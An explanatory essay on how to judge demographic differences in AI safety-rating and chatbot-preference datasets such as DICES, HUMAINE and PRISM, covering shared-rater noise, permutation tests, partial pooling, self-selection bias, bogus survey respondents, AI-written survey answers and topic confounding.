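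### When ratings share a rater

All these corrections start from p-values, which are often wrong because ordinary tests treat each rating as independent evidence. In DICES, only 104 people made the 36,400 judgements of the 350 conversations, so one strict rater affects hundreds of ratings. Ratings of the same conversation are also related, because nearly everyone rates an obviously offensive one "unsafe". In Homan and colleagues' baseline model of the wider DICES data, the identities of the rater and the conversation alone accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings.

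Treating ratings from the same person as independent can make an estimate look far too precise. Suppose a group has nine raters, and the rate at which people call conversations unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across individuals. The group's average then has a standard error of at least 20/√9, or 6.7 points, no matter how many conversations each person judges. An analyst who treated the group's 3,150 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.9 points, and would find statistically significant differences between most pairs of such groups, even if the groups differed only by chance.

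A permutation test avoids the mistake by shuffling the group labels among people while keeping each person's answers together. Suppose four younger and four older raters each judge 350 conversations, and the four younger raters are the four strictest. There are 70 ways to assign four "younger" labels to eight people. Only two of them put the four strictest raters in the same group, labeled either younger or older, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Having everyone judge another 350 conversations wouldn't lower it, because there would still be 70 ways to assign the labels. With three people in each group there are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With larger groups there are too many arrangements to list, so a program tries a few thousand at random.

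The same idea can correct for a search. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, by Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), describes a program that searches a huge number of subgroups for the one a prediction model is most biased against. To test whether that subgroup's score could be due to chance, the program compares it with the highest subgroup scores that arise when there is no bias. An analyst of preference data could shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, record the largest gap, and do this a thousand times. If the largest gap in the real data exceeds 95% of the gaps recorded from shuffled data, the search alone probably didn't produce it. For ISIS-2, this would mean assigning star signs at random and picking the two with the worst results each time.

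### What survives in GRASP

Prabhakaran and colleagues used permutation tests and then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They shuffled the demographic profiles of the DICES raters, recalculated how much each group's members agreed with each other and with outsiders, and counted how often the shuffled values were more extreme than the real one. They also divided agreement within the group by agreement with outsiders. A score above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

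Applying these three measures to the 20 groups in DICES, which include combinations such as Black women, makes 60 tests. Seventeen results were significant before correction for multiple testing, and two were afterwards. White men agreed with each other more than with outsiders, and Latine women had unusually high agreement with everyone else. The first result is based on nine people, and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute it to White men choosing "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

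As the paper points out, 17 findings is far more than the three that a 5% test should produce by chance, but the expected number should be six. The p-value counts only shuffled values on the same side as the real one, whether that side is high or low, so each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm. This also makes the correction only half as strict as it appears. The 17 findings overlap too, since the third measure is a ratio of the other two and Latine women are part of the Latine group. At least one of the findings is probably real, but the data can't show which.

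The paper's other dataset, D3, gives a much clearer result. In it, 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. For groups defined by age, gender or region alone, 19 of 42 tests were significant, and 13 remained so after correction. In DICES, leaving out the combined groups, 4 of 30 tests were significant, and none remained so after correction. D3 had more than 500 raters in every region, whereas the DICES groups had between 13 and 57 people, so D3's tests could detect much smaller differences. Perhaps people in different parts of the world also disagree more about offence than Americans of different ethnicities do about safety. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that the correction doesn't remove every significant result.

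New data are a better check than any correction. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, applied the GRASP measures to two further American datasets, one of comments on cable-news videos and one of posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. In both datasets, political independents agreed with each other more than expected, and Republican men agreed with each other less than expected. Women agreed with each other less than expected in the first dataset but more than expected in the second.

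Internal agreement was above chance in both datasets or below chance in both for eight of the 11 groups in the tables. Coin flips would match at least that often about one time in nine. For agreement with outsiders, the two datasets matched for six of the 11 groups, about what coin flips would give. The comments and the raters differed between the datasets, so a reversal could be genuine. Still, the first study's finding that women disagree among themselves about offensive comments did not hold in the second.

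### Pulling small groups towards the average

Corrections lead to a yes or no. A developer often needs a best guess at the size of a gap, and partial pooling provides one. It estimates each group's gap while pulling it towards the overall average, more strongly when the group's data are few. In the simplest case,

pooled gap = d × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where d is the observed gap between a group and the average, s is its standard error, and τ (tau) is the typical size of the true gaps between groups. Suppose a group is 10 points from the average with a standard error of 5, and true gaps are typically about 3 points. The pooled gap is 10 × 9/(9 + 25), or 2.6 points, with an uncertainty of about 2.6 either way. On its own the 10-point gap would just count as significant. With more data and a standard error of 1, the pooled gap would be 9 points.

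We estimate τ from all the groups together. Sampling error alone would give the observed gaps a standard deviation of 5. If their standard deviation is 5.8, the variance of the true gaps is 5.8² − 5², or about 9, so τ is about 3. If the observed gaps vary no more than sampling error predicts, τ is zero and every group's estimate is the overall average. In 1988, the ISIS-2 group recommended this sort of method for any subgroup that stands out when there is little sign of real variation between subgroups.

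The objection to partial pooling is that it is unfair to small groups. It moves their estimates furthest toward the overall average, and they are often the minorities whose views a developer most wants to hear. If one small group truly differs by 10 points while the others barely differ, the pooled estimate will miss most of that gap. Pooling lowers the average error across groups, but not necessarily the error for each group. Raw figures also misrepresent small groups, because they can show preferences the group doesn't hold, and these would change with each new sample. The only way to represent a small group fairly is to collect more data from it, which will also bring the pooled estimate closer to the group's raw figure.

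### Combinations of labels in DICES

Homan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to 101,286 safety judgements that 252 raters in the United States and India made about 1,340 conversations. A Bayesian model starts from a stated assumption about plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with the data. This one addresses the shared-rater problem by estimating a strictness for each rater and a severity for each conversation, with pooling across raters and across conversations. It also includes effects for ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection, and lets the other effects differ between ethnic groups.

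That last step makes it possible to test combinations. A model with separate effects for being East Asian and for being a woman assumes that women and men differ by the same amount in every ethnic group. An interaction term measures departures from that assumption. For East Asian women the term was 0.465, where 1 means no departure, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.93. So compared with men of the same ethnic group, East Asian women were less inclined to say "unsafe" than White women were.

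According to the paper, the same number means that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but a comparison with White men has to include the model's other terms. When those terms are multiplied in, the estimate for East Asian women is about 48% lower than for White men in the first phase of data collection and roughly the same in the third.

The model pools raters and conversations but does little to pool groups, because its priors for the group effects are so wide that they barely restrain an extreme estimate. This is clearest for the ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues report that those without education beyond high school were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to find content unsafe. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with a somewhat lower rate, a much higher one, or no difference.

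The main results table has 28 terms that combine ethnicity with gender, age or education, and only the one for East Asian women has an interval that excludes 1. Chance alone would produce one or two such terms. A second model, fitted to the conversations that experts had graded for severity, has two out of 28, but it reuses many of the same ratings. Adding the combinations improved the main model's predictive score by about 0.05%, and Homan and colleagues describe the two versions as having roughly the same predictive power. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that combinations of gender and ethnicity matter strongly. The combinations may matter, but 252 raters spread over so many of them are too few to show it.

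The effect of age is much harder to dismiss. In the version without combinations, its term was 0.67, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.74, meaning that older raters called fewer conversations unsafe. (One passage of the paper states the opposite, but the tables, a figure caption and the discussion agree on this direction.)

### How much HUMAINE's ranks move by luck

HUMAINE does pool its groups. Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

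P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here ν (nu) sets how common ties are, and η (eta) is A's advantage over B for a particular participant. To calculate η, the researchers start with the difference in the two models' general skill. They then add adjustments for how much the participant's age, ethnic and political groups favour each model, divided by √3 so that the three together count as much as one.

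Each set of adjustments has its own τ, so the estimated differences can be larger for age than for politics, for example. The prior for τ is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/12. When τ equals that mean, a typical adjustment changes an even contest from 50–50 to about 52–48, leaving ties aside. The prior gives only a 5% probability to a τ large enough for a typical adjustment to move the contest past 57–43. Petrova and colleagues therefore started by assuming that groups differ little, and the model estimates larger differences only if the votes support them.

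The group sizes give a rough estimate of how much noise the pooling had to remove. Each of the 22 groups has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Every comparison involves two of the 28 models, so in a group with 2,200 comparisons, each model appears about 157 times. Its win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. HUMAINE's score is a model's expected number of points from playing each of the 27 others once, so the standard error of the score is 27 × 0.04, or about 1 point.

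One point is large compared with the gaps between models in this table. If the 28 scores were evenly spread between 7 and 20, neighbouring models would be about half a point apart. Two neighbours would then be ranked in the wrong order within a group more than a third of the time, and a mid-table model would move nearly two places on average by chance alone. The program that chose the pairings favoured close contests, which changes the exact figures but not the overall conclusion.

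At the prior's average τ, a typical group adjustment is about 0.6 points of score. With a standard error of 1 point, the model's pooling formula keeps 0.36/(0.36 + 1), or about a quarter, of a group's raw difference from the overall score. It keeps more if the τ estimated from the votes is larger.

The paper reports 119,890 judgements, but each comparison ended with five questions, so there were 23,978 comparisons. The number of comparisons is the right one for judging noise, because five answers about one conversation are closely related. The 22 groups of 2,200 comparisons add up to about 48,000, twice the actual number, probably because each comparison counts towards every group its participant belongs to, such as an age group and a political group. If so, the age and politics results come largely from the same votes. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes a later version with nearly 27,000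 evaluators and over 100,000 comparisons, a figure that probably counts each question separately too.

HUMAINE had almost as many participants as comparisons, so most people contributed one comparison each. This means a few unusual raters can't dominate a group, as they could in DICES.

Noise also explains much of the paper's appendix on combinations of labels, where combinations account for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of labels. Three age bands crossed with three political groups give nine tie rates, which have eight independent differences among them. Four of these belong to the separate effects of age and politics and four to their combination, so if the tie rates were random, the combination would account for half of the variation on average. In the larger tables, it would account for between 55% and 63%. All six reported figures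 are below what noise alone would give on average, so they are no evidence that combinations matter.

### Why the age result may still be real

The same reasoning gives some support to HUMAINE's main finding, that rankings shift more with age than with ethnicity or politics. HUMAINE used the same statistical model and the same sceptical prior for all three sets of groups, and the groups were of similar size. If the shifts were only noise, they should be about equally large, but the shift for age is 2.8 places, about twice the shift for either ethnicity or politics.

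This argument is weakened because chance could also make many AI models shift rank together. The statistical model learns a separate τ for age, so a few chance votes that inflated it would loosen the pooling for every age group at once. Petrova and colleagues report rank shifts instead of τ because ranks are easier to interpret. An interval for each τ would have been more useful here, since it would show whether age stands out by more than the uncertainty in the estimates.

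The released data allow two better tests. The first is to shuffle the participants' ages within each country, refit the statistical model, record the average rank shift, and repeat this several hundred times. If the observed shift of 2.8 places is much larger than almost all the shuffled results, chance isn't a serious explanation. The second is to check whether the models that gain with age in the United States also gain in Britain, where the participants are different people. Petrova and colleagues give two examples, Magistral and Gemini, that moved in the same direction in both countries, but they could have picked those two because they fitted, so the test should include all 28 models. Chance differences in one country should be unrelated to those in the other, so a strong correlation would be hard to explain by luck. Until someone runs these tests, it is more likely than not that the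 age groups' votes really differed, though perhaps by less than 2.8 places.

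## Does the difference come from who took part?

Even when chance can't explain a gap between two samples, the groups they come from may have the same preferences. Suppose half of younger people and half of older people are keen on technology. In both age groups, 70% of the keen people and 40% of the others prefer chatbot A, so 55% of each group prefers it. A study then recruits volunteers online. The younger volunteers resemble other young people, and 55% of them choose A. But 90% of the older volunteers are keen on technology, because older people who aren't keen rarely sign up for online studies. So 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67% of the older volunteers choose A. The study finds a 12-point age gap that doesn't exist in the population, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the finding look more certain.

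This is self-selection. People decide for themselves whether to take part, and those who do may be unlike the rest of their group. Self-selection can also hide a real gap. If only 20% of older people were keen on technology, 46% of all older people would prefer A, compared with 55% of younger people. But if half of the older volunteers were keen, they would prefer A as often as the younger volunteers do.

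HUMAINE's age result could understate or overstate the true difference. Older people on Prolific probably use technology more than others their age. If that makes their taste in chatbots more like younger people's, the true age difference is larger than the one Petrova and colleagues reported. If older people who use technology a lot have unusual tastes of their own, the true difference could be smaller. HUMAINE's data can't show which is true, because they don't include people's experience with AI.

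### What reweighting can repair

A sample may contain too few older people (imbalance between groups), and those it does contain may be unlike other older people (selection within a group). Post-stratification, which reweights a sample to match census figures, corrects the imbalance but not the selection.

Suppose the population in the example is half young and half old, but 80% of the volunteers are young. Without weights, 57.4% of the sample prefers A. To match the census, an analyst multiplies each younger vote by 0.625 and each older vote by 2.5. The weighted figure is 61%, which is further from the true 55%, because the weights give more influence to the group with the unusual volunteers. The age gap is still 12 points, because multiplying every vote in a group by the same number doesn't change that group's average.

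Finer weights can help. For example, if graduates are more likely to be keen on technology, weighting by age and education together will move the older group's average part of the way towards the truth. But the analyst needs population figures for whatever makes people volunteer, and censuses don't measure enthusiasm for technology. Kirk and colleagues tried to match PRISM's British and American samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The "representative" samples still differed somewhat from the census on those measures, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

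### A formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far a sample's average is from the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the population, between taking part and giving a particular answer. If A's supporters and B's supporters are equally likely to take part, ρ is zero.

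The derivation starts by giving everyone in the population a number R, which is 1 if they took part and 0 if they didn't. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between R and the answer, divided by f. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, and R's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people's recorded answers are genuine.

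Suppose ρ is 0.02 and 100,000 people volunteer from a population of 10 million, so f is 1%. If the population is evenly split between A and B, σ is 0.5. The error is then 0.02 × √99 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points. About 60% of the volunteers would prefer A, and the conventional margin of error would be only 0.3 points.

A random sample of only 25 people would have a typical error of 10 points, since 0.5/√25 = 0.1. In general, the size of the equivalent random sample is about f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ². If a million people volunteered and ρ stayed the same, their answers would be as accurate as those of a random sample of about 280.

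A correlation of 0.02 is enough to produce a 10-point error here because so few people took part. 1.2% of A's supporters volunteered and 0.8% of B's, so A's supporters were 50% more likely to volunteer. If only one person in 10,000 had taken part and A's supporters were still 50% more likely to volunteer, the correlation would be 0.002 and the error would again be 10 points. For a small sample from a large population, the ratio between the two participation rates is therefore easier to judge than ρ.

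Meng applied the formula to the 2016 American presidential election, for which all the polls together may have reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and responding. A correlation of that size would arise if Trump's supporters were about 10% less likely to respond than everyone else. It would make an estimate of his support from 2.3 million answers only about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way larger datasets can make people more confident in wrong conclusions.

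Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. Meng could estimate it only because the election later revealed the true vote, and nothing similar reveals the whole population's chatbot preferences.

### Do the errors cancel in a comparison?

The error in a subgroup difference is one group's error minus the other's. If relying on volunteers inflates measured support for A by 10 points in both age groups, the gap between them is still correct. If it inflates only the older group's figure, the gap is wrong by 10 points. If it also lowers the younger group's figure by 5 points, the gap is wrong by 15.

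Errors may well partly cancel when all the participants come from the same platform. People of any age who join Prolific probably share some traits, and if these affect young and old participants' votes equally, the gap between the two age groups will be about right even though both averages are wrong.

But the formula also shows why the two groups' errors are unlikely to cancel completely. Suppose ρ, the correlation between taking part and preferring A, is 0.02 in both age groups, but 4% of younger people take part and only 1% of older people do. The younger group's error is 0.02 × √24 × 0.5, or about 5 points, and the older group's is about 10, so the comparison is wrong by about 5 points. The older group's error is larger because volunteers can differ more from the rest of their group when a smaller share of the group takes part.

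American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination can be used to test whether such errors cancel in practice, because the government also counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count from January to May 2021. Delphi–Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 every two weeks, and the Axios–Ipsos poll had about 1,000 per round.

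By mid-May, Delphi–Facebook overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios–Ipsos by about 4. The official count could itself have been off by a few points, but not by enough to change this pattern. The Axios–Ipsos margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, Delphi–Facebook's estimate from 250,000 weekly responses was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

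Delphi–Facebook was also unreliable for comparing places, periods and subgroups. Its organisers had said that these comparisons were its purpose and that people should treat its totals with caution. For the March data, Bradley and colleagues ranked the states by each survey's estimate of vaccine uptake and measured agreement with the official ranking on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Delphi–Facebook scored 0.31 and Household Pulse 0.26. A score of 0.31 means that the survey would put two randomly chosen states in the right order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. By May the scores had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, perhaps because the states by then differed more. The surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

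Better weights wouldn't have solved the problem. Delphi–Facebook didn't weight by education or race, and its weighted sample still had far too few people without a college degree. But Household Pulse weighted by both and was nearly as wrong. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March round of the Axios–Ipsos data by age and gender alone, much as Delphi–Facebook did. With these cruder weights, Axios–Ipsos overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook at the time. Most of the difference must therefore have come from something other than the weights, and recruitment is the most likely explanation. Ipsos recruits by post from a random sample of home addresses and gives internet access to people who have none.

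Household Pulse and Delphi–Facebook also chose at random whom to invite. But Household Pulse could invite only the 81% or so of households for which it had a phone number or email address, and Delphi–Facebook could invite only Facebook users. In both surveys people then decided whether to answer, so the respondents weren't a random sample.

### People who make up their answers

Meng's formula assumes genuine answers. In opt-in surveys, which anyone can sign up for, some participants click through as fast as possible to collect the reward. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, calls them "bogus respondents". They are especially dangerous to subgroup comparisons because they also lie about which group they belong to.

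In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center put the identically worded question to 5,140 people recruited through random sampling of home addresses, and reported the results in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. Only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. On abortion, 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll opposed its being generally legal, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. Pew's better sample did show one age difference, with young adults less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist. Retesting can therefore separate real differences from artifacts even within a single topic.

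An earlier Pew experiment asked opt-in participants whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero, but 12% of adults under 30 said yes. So did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. An analyst who didn't know the true share might have seen a highly significant ethnic difference.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways to remove bogus respondents. Just after the 2024 election, Pew asked 11,114 Americans whether they used a made-up social network called Fizzypress, received payments from an agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on one of two icebreakers. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one. The rate was 22 percentage points higher among self-described Hispanic participants than among non-Hispanic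 White ones. Mercer stresses that many of the people who claimed to be young or Hispanic probably aren't, so the result doesn't mean that young or Hispanic people are bad at surveys.

Bogus respondents may say they are young or Hispanic because researchers often look for such people, so saying this makes it easier to qualify for a survey. The question format may also matter. Hispanic ethnicity was a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes. The list of birth years in Mercer's questionnaire started at 2006, so anyone who picked a year near the top was recorded as 18 or slightly older.

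They also tend to choose whichever answer comes first. Pew randomised the order of the answers to a question about whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay legally. The share of all adults who said they should not be was 9 points higher when that answer came first. The effect was 15 points for those under 30 and 17 for Hispanic participants. Across 13 questions, the average effect was 11 points for the youngest group and 3 for people aged 65 and over. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the youngest group's average to 4 points.

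In a chatbot comparison that randomises which answer comes first, this habit pulls a group's vote towards 50–50. Suppose 70% of younger people and 70% of older people prefer A, but 30% of the supposedly younger participants and 5% of the older ones choose at random. The measured figures are 64% and 69%, so younger people appear to like A less. Random choices alone can't reverse a group's preference, but they can make it look weaker than another group's. Yes/no safety ratings are more vulnerable. In DICES, one yes was enough to mark a conversation unsafe, so a rater who said yes to everything would appear extremely cautious.

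Removing bogus answers can also expose another error. Before any screening, Mercer's survey had Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, close to the true result. Removing people who failed the trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead, although Trump won. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the genuine participants, and the bogus participants had hidden this because they disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, bogus participants favoured Joe Biden, so they may pick whoever won.

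The 18% figure shouldn't be applied to PRISM or HUMAINE. Mercer's participants came from a marketplace that pools people from many sources, and Mercer deliberately screened no one out. PRISM and HUMAINE recruited through Prolific, which checks identities. HUMAINE's participants also had to hold a conversation, while a separate AI model checked for one-word messages, repeated text and obvious disengagement. The researchers removed anyone who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

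Bogus answers are also an unlikely explanation for HUMAINE's tie rates. People who pretend to be young and never choose a tie would lower the youngest group's rate, but they would have to make up about 22% of that group to lower it from a true rate of 12.5%, the same as the oldest group's, to the observed 9.7%.

### Answers from AI

Some survey answers now come from AI systems. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI to help them answer, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain accounts on a survey platform without human involvement. The evidence differs for each.

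The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) describes an agent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood that completed surveys and evaded the usual checks. Rothschild and colleagues accept that an agent can complete a single survey but argue that nobody has shown agents operating undetected on a well-run platform at scale. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

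Two studies tried to measure how common AI agents are among survey participants. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang and colleagues ran AI-detection tests on seven platforms. According to the Association for Psychological Science, about 2% of verified humans failed the tests, compared with 6% of participants on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2% of the humans on Prolific, about 4% of participants there were agents.

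The other study found fewer AI responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that researchers led by Andrew Gordon, who also co-wrote HUMAINE, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. They recruited only participants with high approval ratings, which may explain some of the difference. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

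Both studies suggest that AI agents wrote a small share of the responses on Prolific, although this could change quickly. HUMAINE's check for low-effort messages wouldn't have caught a fluent chatbot.

Participants who ask AI for help are probably a bigger problem. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the evidence, puts reported AI use at close to a third in text-heavy paid online tasks. It warns that when people consult AI before forming an answer, their answers look human but contain the AI's distortions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that participants report using AI routinely.

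Participants who copy a chatbot's answers could create a group difference in preference data. Suppose younger and older people are both evenly split between answers A and B, but a chatbot picks A 80% of the time. If 30% of younger participants and 10% of older ones copy the chatbot's choice, A gets 59% of the younger vote and 53% of the older vote. The 6-point gap exists only because more of the younger participants copied the chatbot, and a developer who trained on these data would partly be training on another model's output.

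### English-speaking crowdworkers as world regions

Most of Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States live in Europe or North America. To counter this, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies for PRISM, with quotas meant to give each region a similar number of participants. They also balanced the number of men and women where they could. The quotas reduced the imbalance between regions, but they couldn't make the Prolific workers in a country such as Japan representative of its population.

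PRISM's English requirement worsens selection bias within regions. It excludes hardly anyone in Britain but most people in Japan. People in Japan who speak fluent English often have more education, higher incomes or time abroad, any of which could affect what they want from a chatbot. Because the requirement is much more selective in some countries than in others, the resulting errors are unlikely to cancel out. Pay may also select people differently, since PRISM's £9 an hour is a modest wage in Britain but a good one in many poorer countries.

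In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, 84% of PRISM's participants had used a language model, directly or inside another product, and only 10% were not familiar with them at all. The dataset includes each person's answers, so an analyst could check whether the regional rankings still differ among people with similar experience.

Selection could also make regions look more alike than they are. English speakers who do online work in Tokyo, Nairobi and London may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours. Agreement between regions in PRISM would therefore be weak evidence that the wider populations agree.

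On some platforms, even the country label may be false. The Association for Psychological Science describes studies of Mechanical Turk workers that Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and colleagues ran between 2018 and 2023. They showed participants pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which many Indians call a brinjal. Of the participants with a history of poor-quality data, 96% gave the Indian names, and video interviews confirmed that such participants were real people. If 20% of a study's "Americans" lived in India and the two countries truly differed by 10 points, the measured gap would be 8 points.

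Crowdworkers can still adequately represent the public as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) says that opt-in polls sometimes match random samples on the views of adults overall, but have produced wrong results for young adults and for rare behaviours. In a 2023 Pew study that Mercer cites, the average errors for young and Hispanic adults were nearly twice as large as for the general population. A crowdwork study could therefore get the overall ranking of chatbots about right but be wrong about how groups differ.

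### Checking for selection

Recording who refuses, who drops out and who is removed in each group can help researchers tell whether participation explains a difference. In PRISM, 104 people completed the opening survey but never rated a model. Their survey answers are in the dataset, so researchers can check whether they were older or less familiar with AI than those who continued. If dropping out depends on experience with AI in one region but not in another, the regional comparison is suspect. This check doesn't cover people who never joined Prolific.

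Mercer's results show why it's worth keeping data on people who refuse. Some pollsters ask for a name and address and keep only people they can find in voter records. When Mercer tried this, the data got worse. The share of young adults who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions rose from 10% to 25%. About half the participants had declined to give their details, and they were more honest than those who agreed. Only 3% of them said yes that often, compared with 12% of those who agreed. This was visible only because Pew had let the people who declined finish the survey.

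Recruiting through several channels also helps. If an age gap appears among Prolific workers but not among people who responded to a letter, recruitment is a likely cause. If it appears in both groups, Prolific's membership is a less plausible explanation. But different channels can share a bias. Of the two large vaccine surveys, one recruited through Facebook and the other by text message and email, and both overestimated uptake.

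A random sample of home addresses is better evidence because people can't sign themselves up. It also removes most of the incentive for fraud. In Pew's example, someone running five fake accounts on opt-in sites might make $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's own panel earns about $22. Random samples can still give wrong results if certain people don't reply or the weighting is poor. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official vaccination figure.

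Random samples are expensive, but checking a particular age gap takes a smaller one than ranking 28 models. A developer could have 500 younger and 500 older people judge the same pair of answers. The margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, small enough to confirm or rule out a gap of 15 points.

When a new sample isn't possible, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong the selection would have to be to produce the gap. For a choice between A and B, the calculation is simple:

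odds of A in the sample = odds of A in the population × r

Here r is the participation rate of A's supporters divided by that of B's supporters. In the earlier example, 70% of people under 35 and 40% of people over 55 chose A. If the true figure were 55% in both groups, A's supporters would have to be 1.9 times as likely as B's to take part in the younger group, and B's supporters 1.8 times as likely as A's in the older group. A gap between 55% and 50% would require only that A's supporters be 22% more likely than B's to take part in one of the groups.

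Meng suggests taking plausible values from similar surveys where the truth later became known. In the 2016 election example, one side was about 10% more likely to respond. In April 2021, when about half of American adults had had a vaccine dose, Delphi–Facebook's error was as large as it would have been if vaccinated people were nearly twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. These surveys weren't about chatbots, so they give only a rough range. They suggest that selection could easily produce a 5-point gap, but a 30-point gap would need strong selection in opposite directions in the two groups.

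Selection could produce a difference in tie rates as large as the one HUMAINE found. Even with no true difference between age groups, it would appear if older people who tend to declare ties were a third more likely to take part than other older people. There is no obvious reason why they would be. Older volunteers who are comfortable with technology might instead be more decisive than their peers, in which case the true difference is larger than the one measured.

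## Were the groups answering the same question?

Suppose men and women have the same taste in chatbots. Both prefer model A to model B in 70% of conversations about coding and 40% of conversations about personal advice. But two thirds of the men's conversations are about coding, compared with one third of the women's. Men therefore prefer A in 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 40% = 60% of their conversations, and women in 1/3 × 70% + 2/3 × 40% = 50%. A study that let people choose their own topics would find a 10-point gender gap, even with a large, representative sample.

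Topic is a confounder in this example, meaning a third factor related to both group and answer. With two topics and identical tastes, the gap between men and women equals the difference in their topic shares multiplied by the difference in A's win rate between the topics, or 1/3 × 30 = 10 points. The gap disappears if men and women discuss the two topics in the same proportions, or if A does equally well on both.

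Differences in topic can also hide a difference in taste. Suppose women choose A more often than men do on both topics, in 80% of coding conversations and 50% of advice conversations. Their overall figure is then 60%, the same as the men's. If women chose A only 5 points more often than men on each topic, their overall figure would be 55%, and A would look more popular with men. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

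An analyst can deal with this by comparing men and women within each topic, or by weighting both groups to the same mix of topics. The unadjusted 50% is still the right figure for a developer who wants to know how well A serves women at present, because it reflects what women actually ask about. But it would be a mistake to train a chatbot to expect that women dislike A's style, because a woman with a coding question would prefer A's answer 70% of the time, just as a man would.

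### What PRISM's participants talked about

In PRISM, some models did better in certain kinds of conversation. For example, zephyr-7b ranked high on controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, and claude-2 did the opposite. Topic could therefore confound group comparisons if the groups raised different subjects, and Kirk and colleagues tested whether they did.

The researchers used a language model to convert each of the 8,011 opening prompts into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar prompts with a clustering program. The program put about 70% of the prompts into 22 topics, such as job search, abortion and the weather, and left the rest unassigned. For each topic, the researchers ran a regression to estimate how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion affected the probability of raising it, controlling for which of PRISM's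 three kinds of conversation the prompt opened.

The 22 regressions produced 638 identity coefficients, each comparing one group with a reference group, such as women with men. Of these, 73 (11.4%) were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance should produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those aged 18 to 24, and less about relationships and job hunting. Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants. People from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

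This is good evidence that groups raise different topics, but there are probably fewer than 73 separate differences. If Americans are unusually interested in abortion, every other region will differ from them, so one fact will appear as several findings. Chance may also produce more than six significant results. A group of 20 people would have written roughly 115 prompts. If a topic makes up 1.5% of all prompts, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that nobody in the group raised it. With no variation within the group, the regression would treat the group's true rate as almost exactly zero, so the difference from the reference group could easily look significant.

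It is also hard to tell which demographic label explains a difference. Participants born in the Middle East asked more about the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% were Jewish. Kirk and colleagues point out that nationality, ethnicity or religion could be responsible.

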